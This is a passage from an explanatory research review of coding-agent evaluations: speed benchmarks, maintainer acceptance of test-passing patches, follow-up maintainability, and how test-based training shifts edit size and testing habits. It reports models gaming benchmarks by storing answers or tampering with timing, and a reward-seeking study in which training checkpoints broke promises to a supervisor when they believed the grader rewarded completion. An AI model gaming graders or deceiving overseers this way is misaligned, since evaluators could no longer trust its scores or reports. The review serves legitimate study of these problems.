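GSO contains 102 tasks based on optimisations that developers made in real projects. An agent succeeds if its patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the developer's speedup. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first to reach 25%, according to an update from GSO (2025). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering* page lists scores of 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.2% for GPT-5.5. Both models have since had successors, so the best current agents may do better.

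Some of these gains are not genuine. GSO's maintainers found that top models sometimes store answers in advance or tamper with the timing software, so its leaderboard now includes a score that penalises such tricks. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) also found that some large speedups came from shortcuts specific to the benchmark. Measuring speed therefore protects the norm of efficiency only if the measurement is hard to game.

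*SWE-fficiency* (2025) covers 498 tasks in nine widely used scientific and data libraries. It reported that agents achieved less than 0.23 times the experts' speedup on average, which sounds as if they were far behind on a typical task. That impression comes largely from the scoring formula. For each task, the benchmark divides the agent's speedup by the expert's to get a ratio sᵢ, then takes the harmonic mean of the ratios:

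score = N / Σ [1 / max(sᵢ, 0.001)]

Here N is the number of tasks. An agent that equals the expert on every task scores 1. If it equals the expert on 497 tasks and gets the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the last one, its score drops to 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the total in the denominator for the agents they examined. The median ratio gives a very different picture:

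| Model | Official score | Median ratio to expert speedup | Tasks faster than the expert, out of 498 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.497 | 38 |

By early 2026, the best agents matched the expert on a typical task but sometimes failed badly. The official score is useful to someone who cares most about those failures, but it summarizes ordinary performance poorly. The same caution applies to the later score of 0.348 that LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* (2026) page lists for MiniMax M3.

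Chen and colleagues compared the best of ten agents' patches for each task with the expert's. The best patch matched or beat the expert's on 384 of the 450 tasks whose timings were consistent across machines. On the other 66, it achieved a median of 85% of the expert's speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. In about half of those 66, the agent used the same broad kind of optimisation as the expert but applied it less thoroughly.

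Two benchmarks from November 2026 include newer models. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures improvement over the starting program rather than over the expert's version, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) includes 18 optimisation tasks that agents complete in many steps. The agents' code was correct in 94.3% of the steps, and in 88.2% of the steps that missed full credit, it was correct but not fast enough. Agents asked to make code faster now seldom break it, but they often stop before reaching the target.

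### Being able to optimise and doing it unasked

All these benchmarks measure what agents can do when speed is the task. Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces the GSO prompt, which gives the agent a script and asks it to make the script run faster. The prompt also recommends writing a timing script, editing the code and confirming the improvement. An ordinary bug report provides none of this, so an agent that can match an expert on GSO might still write patch C when somebody reports that the totals are wrong.

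The norm also requires much less than these benchmarks do. Careful engineers avoid obvious waste, such as searching the whole list again for every order, but they don't optimise every function they touch. Avoiding such waste takes no profiling or special expertise, so a model could fail most GSO tasks and still follow the norm.

Evidence about the unprompted habit is much thinner. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study by Niu and colleagues, which found that the efficiency of generated code was unrelated to the model's size or to how often its code was correct. This fits the prediction that pass/fail rewards should have no consistent effect on efficiency. But the study compares different models, not the same model before and after training, and it concerns generated code in general, not agents' patches to real repositories.

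Agents may be less likely than people to measure whether an optimisation worked. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a comparison of 324 performance pull requests from agents and 83 from people, in which 45.7% of the agents' requests described some form of validation, compared with 63.6% of the human ones. The human sample is small, and some agents may have run measurements without mentioning them. Measurement does seem to help agents. In another study the paper cites, an agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs in .NET projects rose from 3% to 20% when researchers had it benchmark its own fixes.

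A direct test of the habit would use ordinary bug reports that don't mention speed. Researchers would run the agents' patches that pass the tests, along with the developers' patches, on inputs of increasing size and compare how time and memory use grow. In the shop example, doubling the number of orders would roughly double patch A's running time and quadruple patch C's. The inputs would have to stay within realistic sizes for the code.

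## Is code that passes the tests acceptable to those who take it over?

Counts of excess edits, broad exception catches and slow loops cover only the norms that researchers have thought to measure. Maintainers who judge a whole patch before merging it, and developers who later change the code, can find broken norms that no scanner looks for. They can also find bugs that the tests missed, so a rejected patch is not always evidence of a broken norm.

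### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches included 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that served as a check on those tests.

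The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the patch. This matters because reviewers tend to rate AI-written code lower than human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactors, which restructure code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human one, and only 21 rated it higher.

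METR was lenient towards the models in some respects. It removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers not to object to missing tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. On average, they thought the human patches were 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably reflect differences in taste over the finishing touches. To correct for these rejections, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a corrected score of 50%.

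Even after this correction, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. The maintainers accepted a little over a third of the agents' passing patches. With the correction, they would reject roughly half.

The comparison with human developers is unequal because they usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could resolve many of the problems.

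### Wrong fixes and broken norms

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

Only the complaints about quality clearly show that a patch violated a tacit norm. A patch to the shop function that adds up two orders correctly but ignores a customer's third is a wrong fix, and a better test would catch it. Patch B, with its catch-all block, fixes the reported bug but still deserves a complaint about quality. Patches that break other code are harder to classify. METR's definition covers patches that touch unrelated code and cause breakages. The unrelated edit may violate the norm of keeping changes small, but the breakage is an ordinary bug.

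The 24-point gap includes all of these, so it overstates how often passing patches were unacceptable only because of a norm. The mixture also changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue.
- Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet. Its main advance was that many failures of the tests gave way to patches whose only fault was poor quality.
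- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models, which fits its large excess edits in Zhu and colleagues' study.

So a model can get better at passing tests before its code becomes more acceptable, though the next model may then catch up. METR estimated that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

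METR lists other limits. It used one benchmark and one agent set-up, the maintainers had no automated checks to consult, and they might have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since replaced.

### Maintainers' standards and newer models

As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, which lists its shorter research updates, included no repeat of the study with newer models. The closest later work is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells coding agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers wrote for 36 open-source projects, along with the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it.

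A patch scores zero if it fails any blocker, meaning a condition a maintainer would insist on. The other conditions affect only how high the score is. Tests and scripts check some conditions, including limits on which files a patch may change, and a language model checks others, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

A patch can produce the correct output and still break a norm. In one task, the agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The output is correct because the function currently writes to standard error too. But if somebody later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker.

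Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100, and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest subset, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus model. Scores from different dates may not be comparable, because Cognition has since released versions 1.1 and 2.0 of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that Cognition flags for unfair use of the internet.

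FrontierCode shows that leading models still often missed maintainers' requirements in mid-2026, but it does not replicate METR's result. It uses tasks chosen for their difficulty, its scores count wrong fixes and broken norms together, and it has no human baseline like METR's 68%.

At least one maintainer has seen ordinary contributions improve. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library now involve AI. He writes that over the past year AI fixes went from wrong or "lazy band-aids" to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". People also worked on many of these contributions, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

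### Tests that reject good code

Good code can also fail the tests. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found four common faults, three of which can make a good patch fail: tests that enforce implementation details the task never mentioned, task descriptions that leave out requirements the tests check, and misleading task descriptions. The fourth fault, tests that cover too little, lets incomplete patches pass.

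Five software engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged, and the reviews identified 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken. For 9.4% of all 731 tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was low coverage, so most of the broken tasks had a different main fault.

Whether a test is over-strict or enforces a tacit norm depends on whether a careful engineer could work out what it requires. If every similar function in a project starts with `get_`, a test that requires `get_total` enforces a convention that the agent could have found. But if the developer just happened to call the function `order_sum`, the agent could not have worked out that name. OpenAI's reviewing agents had access to each repository because nearby code often resolves what looks like an ambiguity.

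Over-strict tests probably had little effect on METR's result. The maintainers reviewed the 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a much higher rate of flaws, but it examined tasks chosen because a model kept failing them, where bad tests should be most common.

### Agents building on agents' code

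Another way to judge code is to see how well the next change goes. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a framework called CodeThread for this purpose. It turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

1. Delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, and have a language model describe what they did.
2. Ask an agent to rewrite the functions from that description. Keep the result only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests and still fails all the fail-to-pass tests, so that the original bug or missing feature remains.
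3. Give the agent the original task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the rewritten code, and run the benchmark's tests on both results.

The task, the agent and the tests are the same both times, so any consistent difference should come from the code the agent inherits. This table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. It includes only tasks that all four models attempted:

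| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The FeatBench figures are based on only 16 tasks, so a single task moves them by about 6 points. The overall pattern across all the runs is more reliable. In 454 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other, and in 64.3% of these it succeeded on the human version. Because each agent ran only once on each version, chance alone would produce many such splits, but about equally in each direction. Over all the pairs, including those without a split, the success rate was about 5 points lower when agents built on agent code.

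Patel and colleagues found that four standard measures of the inherited code's complexity and length did not predict which version wins a split. But if the agent's rewrite had changed how a function validates its input or handles errors, the odds that human code would win were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). Human code also won more often on easier tasks, and when the agent wrote a longer second patch for agent code than for human code. All the features together explained only a small part of the variation.

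In one example from a C program, the developers' function returned zero when an operation failed, so the calling code could detect the failure. The agent's version searched the error message for certain keywords and, if it found them, printed the error and continued. This later made a test fail. It looks like a real breach of the norm for handling errors, because the function didn't report the failure to the calling code.

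However, the label covers any departure from the developers' behaviour, good or bad. In another example, the agent wrongly left out a check, so its function accepted a pair of lists that the developers' version rejected. The task descriptions may also have caused some of the departures. A sample description for the astronomy library Astropy tells the agent to handle a model with no outputs "gracefully" by returning a matrix of zeros, and an agent that adds a fallback because the task asks for one has not broken a norm.

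These departures don't explain most of the failures either. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the human version succeeded and the agent's rewrite differed from it in more than style. The model attributed the failing test to the difference in 54 cases (20.6%). It classified the failure as unrelated in 74.4%, and the researchers did not identify what caused those failures.

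### Failures that carry over

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, also found that agents' changes make later maintenance harder, but they explain it differently. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from their own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

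Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because on the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

The researchers then separated the pairs according to whether the agent's own starting code passed all the tests from earlier changes:

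| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Difference in new tasks solved | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

"All tests" here means the tests for the new task and for every earlier change. By this stricter standard, the drop is 14.0 points overall, but it disappears when the agent's earlier work passed its tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind unrepaired failures, not code that is harder to maintain.

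Most of these inherited failures look like wrong fixes rather than violations of engineering norms. In 28% of the cases the agent produced no valid change, and in 38% the code ran but gave incorrect results. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, though some of these may reflect the developers' choice of interface rather than an error. The agents never saw the tests, so they had no direct sign that anything was wrong.

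One agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, and failed the hidden tests. The agent's next task was to make a related part of the program accept strings. It reused the faulty line-splitting and failed again when it started from its own code, but it copied the developers' correct approach and succeeded when it started from theirs.

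Code that passes its tests can still make later changes fail. In a scheduling library, an agent had to make a class work under Python 3, which lacks some names that Python 2 provides. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. But code added later relied on the missing names, and with the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests for the third change failed. The agent had failed to anticipate later needs, and the norm of keeping changes small would not have prevented this, because the agent's change was already narrower than the developer's.

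### How far the two studies disagree

Patel and colleagues attribute part of the loss to how agents write code, while Pan and colleagues attribute nearly all of it to tests that already fail. Their average results are close, at about 5 and 5.6 points, but they disagree about code that passes its tests.

Every rewrite in CodeThread passed the existing tests, so inherited failures of those tests cannot explain the 5-point drop. The matching group in SWE-Maintain is the 647 pairs whose starting code passed, where agents' success rate on new tasks was 1.4 points lower. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1, which rules out a 5-point drop for that group but not a 3-point drop. Pan and colleagues' strongest claim, that any disadvantage is at most half a point, applies only to the stricter standard, which also requires the earlier tests to keep passing.

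The studies' designs could explain much of the remaining difference. In CodeThread, the agent had rewritten the functions that the next task concerned, so a small departure from the developers' behaviour was likely to matter. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later changes had no functional connection to the earlier ones. SWE-Maintain's passing group also includes only cases where the agent had passed tests written for its earlier tasks, so it leaves out much of the agents' worst work. A CodeThread rewrite only had to pass the project's existing tests, which might check few of the function's unusual inputs.

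The two explanations also overlap, because the same mistake can be classified differently depending on whether a test covers it. Suppose an agent's function returns zero where the developers' function raises an error. CodeThread classifies this as a change in error handling if no test covers that case yet, while SWE-Maintain counts it as an inherited failure if a test does.

In both studies, conventional measures of code quality were poor predictors of how follow-up work went. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of an agent's earlier change, including how much longer it was than the developers' change, and none predicted when it would hinder the next task. But agents did the follow-up work in both studies, and neither measured how people would fare, who might struggle more with verbose or convoluted code.

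### Merges and reverts in real projects

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 37,623 pull requests in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025, of which five commercial agents had opened 33,596 and people the rest. For merged requests, he checked the next 90 days for signs that somebody had reverted (undone) the change:

| Author | Share of requests merged | Share of merged requests reverted |
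|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |

Codex had a significantly lower revert rate than people, and Devin had a significantly higher one. The other three agents showed no significant difference from people. The combined revert rate for all five agents is about 7.7%, which is well below the human rate only because Codex made more than three quarters of the agents' merged changes. Without Codex, the combined rate is about 13%.

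These differences can't be used to rank the agents by skill. Users choose which agent gets which task, and the typical Claude Code request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the typical human request. The human requests came from 810 projects, while the agents' revert rates also include many other projects. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the request's most-changed file, and a message might refer to a different change. All the agents have also had newer models since July 2025.

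Acceptance by a maintainer is an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the code slower, and nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

Reverts give even less information about norms than METR's rejections do, because Kraishan's data do not record why changes were reverted. A project might revert a change because it hid errors or because it never worked. It might also revert a correct, well-written change because the maintainers no longer wanted the feature.

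## What happens to these habits when models are trained on tests?

Researchers can't tell from a finished agent's patches which stage of training produced a habit such as over-editing. To find the effect of rewarding a model for passing tests, they have to measure the same model on the same tasks before and after that training. They have seldom done this for engineering norms, and the closest studies mostly concern the size of edits to short functions.

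### Repairs before and after training

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *QiMeng-PRepair*. They trained two code models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to repair faulty programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. For training data, they had the models insert bugs into working programs, producing more than 10,000 faulty versions in each language. During training, the model received a description of the problem and a faulty program, wrote eight repairs, and earned a reward for each correct repair, regardless of its size. The KL penalty was weak (coefficient 0.001).

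The researchers tested the models on 164 Python functions with bugs that people had inserted and on 352 faulty Verilog programs. They counted how many lines each repair changed, ignoring comments and formatting. In the table below, a small repair is one that passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

| Model and language | Repairs that passed | Small repairs, share of all attempts | Small repairs, share of passing repairs |
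|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |
| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |

In three of the four cases, small repairs became rarer even though more repairs passed, so larger repairs must have taken their place. The exception is the smaller model on Python, which wrote about as many small repairs as before and many more large ones. It may have fixed the additional bugs by rewriting the function, without changing how it fixed the bugs it could already handle.

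The habit of making larger edits also spread to Verilog when a model was trained only on Python. Small repairs fell from 36.4% to 10.9% of all its Verilog attempts. Its pass rate also fell, from 57.1% to 48.8%, so the larger edits did not help it pass more often.

One of the test functions was supposed to round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15, but it rounded them toward zero. Changing two lines fixes it, but the model trained only on correctness rewrote the whole function and got the negative halves wrong.

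Ke and colleagues conclude that the model learns to make large changes that might produce a correct solution, instead of locating the bug. Their set-up makes this easy because the prompt describes the whole problem and the programs are short enough to rewrite from scratch. A coding agent can't rewrite an entire repository, so the effect could be weaker for agents.

The reward seems to be responsible for the rewriting. The researchers repeated the training with the same data, number of steps and settings, but also penalized large edits. Small repairs by the 7-billion-parameter model rose to 81.6% of attempts in Python and 68.1% in Verilog, so practice at repairing programs doesn't by itself lead to rewriting.

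### Training with a charge for edit size

Zhu and colleagues, who found widespread over-editing in finished models, ran a similar experiment on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They used 4,141 training programs and put between one and ten bugs into each, drawn from 14 kinds. Their main test used 20 other kinds of bug, such as `continue` in place of `break`, to check whether the model had learned a general habit. For each training program, the model wrote 16 repairs, and each repair earned a reward r:

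r = 0.1 − E if the repair passes the tests

r = −0.2 if it fails

Here E is the excess edit distance, as in their study of finished models. In the shop example, patch A (the one-line correction) would score 0.1, patch B (with the catch-all block) −0.04, and patch C (with the slow search) −0.02. A passing repair with E above 0.3 scores lower than a failed one.

The researchers then trained the same model with parts of the reward removed. These are the results on unfamiliar kinds of bug:

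| Reward | Repairs that passed | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Both | 78.2% | 0.050 |

Penalizing edit size reduced excess editing by almost three quarters, and the model passed the tests slightly more often. The edit-size reward works surprisingly well alone because it compares each repair with the known fix, and a repair close to that fix is usually correct. Repairs from the model trained only on correctness added more than three times as much branching and nesting as those from the model trained on both correctness and edit size.

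These results show that a correctness-only reward leaves a lot of over-editing in place, but not that it causes any. Whether it does depends on how much the model over-edited before training, which Zhu and colleagues report only for a different version of the test, with exactly one bug in every program. The untrained model's excess on that version was 0.089, but comparing this with 0.189 would be misleading because the one-bug version gives lower figures in general. For example, the model trained on both parts of the reward scored 0.024 on the one-bug version and 0.050 on the main test.

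The starting point can be roughly estimated from another of their experiments, which trained some models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. With the smallest add-on and the full reward, the model still had an excess of 0.166 on the main test. If that training reduced the excess, the model started above 0.166, and correctness-only training raised the excess by at most about 0.02 and may have lowered it.

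So correctness-only training clearly weakened the habit of making small repairs in Ke and colleagues' models, but probably changed it little in Zhu and colleagues' model. One possible reason is that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had been through later training, so it may have had less of the habit to lose. The studies also measure edits differently, one in lines and the other in tokens.

### Supervised training on small fixes

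Besides reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues tried three ways to teach a model to make small repairs from a fixed set of examples. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning on the known fixes. The second has the untrained model write eight repairs for each program and fine-tunes it on the three smallest that pass. The third, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to prefer the smallest of its passing repairs over the largest.

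| Method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, unfamiliar bugs | Excess, unfamiliar bugs | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Fine-tuning on its own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

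Fine-tuning on known fixes looks best when the test contains only familiar kinds of bug. The model failed more than half the time on unfamiliar ones. It had learned to undo 14 kinds of damage, and its excellent excess score covers only the repairs that passed. It also lost almost half of its score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark, where it scored 32.6% before fine-tuning.

These results fit the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. They also weaken a simple version of the inheritance argument, in which good examples are enough to teach a norm. The supervised model was trained on thousands of perfect minimal fixes but learned something much narrower than "change only what is needed". But pretraining covers far more varied code, so it may teach the norm better than this experiment did.

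Reinforcement learning with the full reward on artificial Python bugs taught the model a habit that carried over to real Java bugs. Its average excess on the Java bugs fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. Because the model repaired so few bugs, this is only modest evidence of transfer.

The habit also takes little training to change. The largest LoRA add-on that Zhu and colleagues tried matched full training almost exactly, with an excess of 0.051. They interpret this as a sign that making small edits is a preference rather than a new skill. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) likewise roughly halved the size of another small model's edits with a reward that combines edit size and test results, but they did not train a version on tests alone for comparison.

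### An agent that tests more of its own work

Ke and colleagues trained models to repair single programs, as did Zhu and colleagues. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a coding agent that works in whole repositories. They used an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. For each task, the agent received a repository and a request that an expert had written, and it earned a reward only if its changes passed every hidden test. The training had no KL penalty and no supervised stage. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data.

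The agent's success rate rose from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-bench Pro V2, a revised version of the benchmark that OpenAI had criticised. Two habits that the reward did not score directly also became more common on this benchmark. The share of attempts in which the agent wrote its own test or scratch file rose from 14.3% to 32.6%, and the share in which it ran tests after its last code change rose from 83.9% to 91.9%.

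One task shows how such a file could help. In Element Web, a chat application, the agent had to look up a setting by its standard name. Before training, the agent used a constant that held an older, experimental name. It ran the existing tests, which did not cover the new lookup, and reported that the change worked. The trained agent made the same mistake, but then wrote a temporary test with the standard name. When the test failed, the agent found the cause, made the lookup work with both names and deleted the test.

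This fits the prediction that an unscored habit becomes more common if it helps outputs pass the tests. An agent that cannot see the hidden tests is more likely to pass them if it checks its own work first. Keeping a patch small or avoiding a slow loop rarely helps it pass.

The gain was smaller on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks. The agent already wrote such files in 82.6% of attempts there before training, and in 85.9% after. On SWE-bench Pro V2, the trained agent generated about twice as many tokens per attempt, so some of the additional testing may reflect longer work.

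Mehta and Chen did not report patch size or code style. Their agent could have become a more careful tester while also writing longer patches or more catch-all blocks, and the published results would look the same.

They do report what happened to another kind of unstated requirement. In AutomationBench, an agent does office work with simulated business software and has to find some of the rules for itself in messages. One task asks it to send statements to clients who owe money, following the company's standard policy. The policy is in a manager's email and sets a minimum balance for sending a statement. The untrained model never opened the inbox, and it sent a statement to a client whose balance was below the minimum.

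Mehta and Chen tested two versions of the model on these tasks, each trained separately from the coding agent. One had learned to use office software under a reward that dropped to zero or below if it changed something it was supposed to leave alone. The other had learned to answer questions about PDF documents, with no such penalty. Both completed more tasks than before, but their records on the rules diverged:

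| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks with at least one broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Office software, with a penalty for forbidden changes | 14.8% → 27.5% | 37.3% → 32.5% |
| Questions about documents | 13.5% → 21.5% | 34.7% → 40.0% |

A model can therefore get better at its tasks while breaking more of the rules around them. The penalty could plausibly explain the difference, but the two versions also trained on different material, and a model that attempts more actions has more chances to break a rule.

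### Reward-seeking

Training might also change what a habit depends on. Suppose two models both let errors surface, one because that is how it normally writes code and the other because it believes the grader rewards it. They would write the same code until something suggested that the grader rewarded hiding errors. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, developed a way to measure "reward-seeking", the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Here, a model "believes" a statement if it acts as though the statement were true.

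Their method gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles, about a fictional world. In this world, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one coding style, while another party prefers the alternative. A second collection of documents swaps the two preferences.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each collection by next-token prediction, as in pretraining.
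3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, without any reminder of the preferences.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy uses the style in question.

The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them. The researchers also tried stating the preferences in the prompt instead, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote the code in the users' style.

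The second party is necessary because a model may assume that everybody wants the same thing. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave a model documents in which EU law favoured a certain style, and the model concluded that OpenAI's leadership must favour it too. If the documents state that the grader and the users disagree, a shift towards the grader's style is harder to explain as an attempt to please users.

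Højmark and colleagues tested three choices of style in Python:

- building a list in a single expression or in a loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching specific errors and returning a fallback value, or letting the program fail at once

They treat all three as neutral, although the last one overlaps with the norm for safe error handling. Their score is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

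gap = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₂/(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers that style, and p₂ is how often it does so when it believes the other party prefers it. If a model catches errors in 60% of programs in the first case and 20% in the second, the gap is 0.41 − (−1.39), or about 1.8. A gap of zero means the model favours neither party.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

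### More training, more attention to the grader

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from the reinforcement learning run that gave OpenAI's o3 its capabilities. None had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints leaned more towards the grader's preference when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When two parties other than the grader disagreed, their leaning changed comparatively little over training. A general improvement in learning from documents would probably have affected all the pairs.

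The trend is less clear for ordinary programming, where it was strong on short Python tasks but smaller and mixed on a set of agentic exercises. Ten of the 14 sets involve an ethical problem, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, because the researchers expected models to think more about grading in ambiguous situations. The main result also combines all three styles, so it doesn't show how much error handling alone changed.

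A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and it can then complete the coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed the two. This is how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

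| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. The 9% shows that it could keep its promise, and nearly always did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task done. A task that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

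These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The evidence also comes from a single training run, with no comparison run under a different reward, so it shows that reward-seeking increased during reinforcement learning, but not whether pass/fail rewards for code caused the increase.

Reward-seeking would make a model's good record on engineering norms in evaluations less reassuring. A model that leaves errors visible because it expects a grader to check for this might stop when it expects a grader that only runs tests. Measuring the model's default habits would not reveal this unless evaluators also varied the kind of grader it expected.

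### Reward hacking on coding tasks

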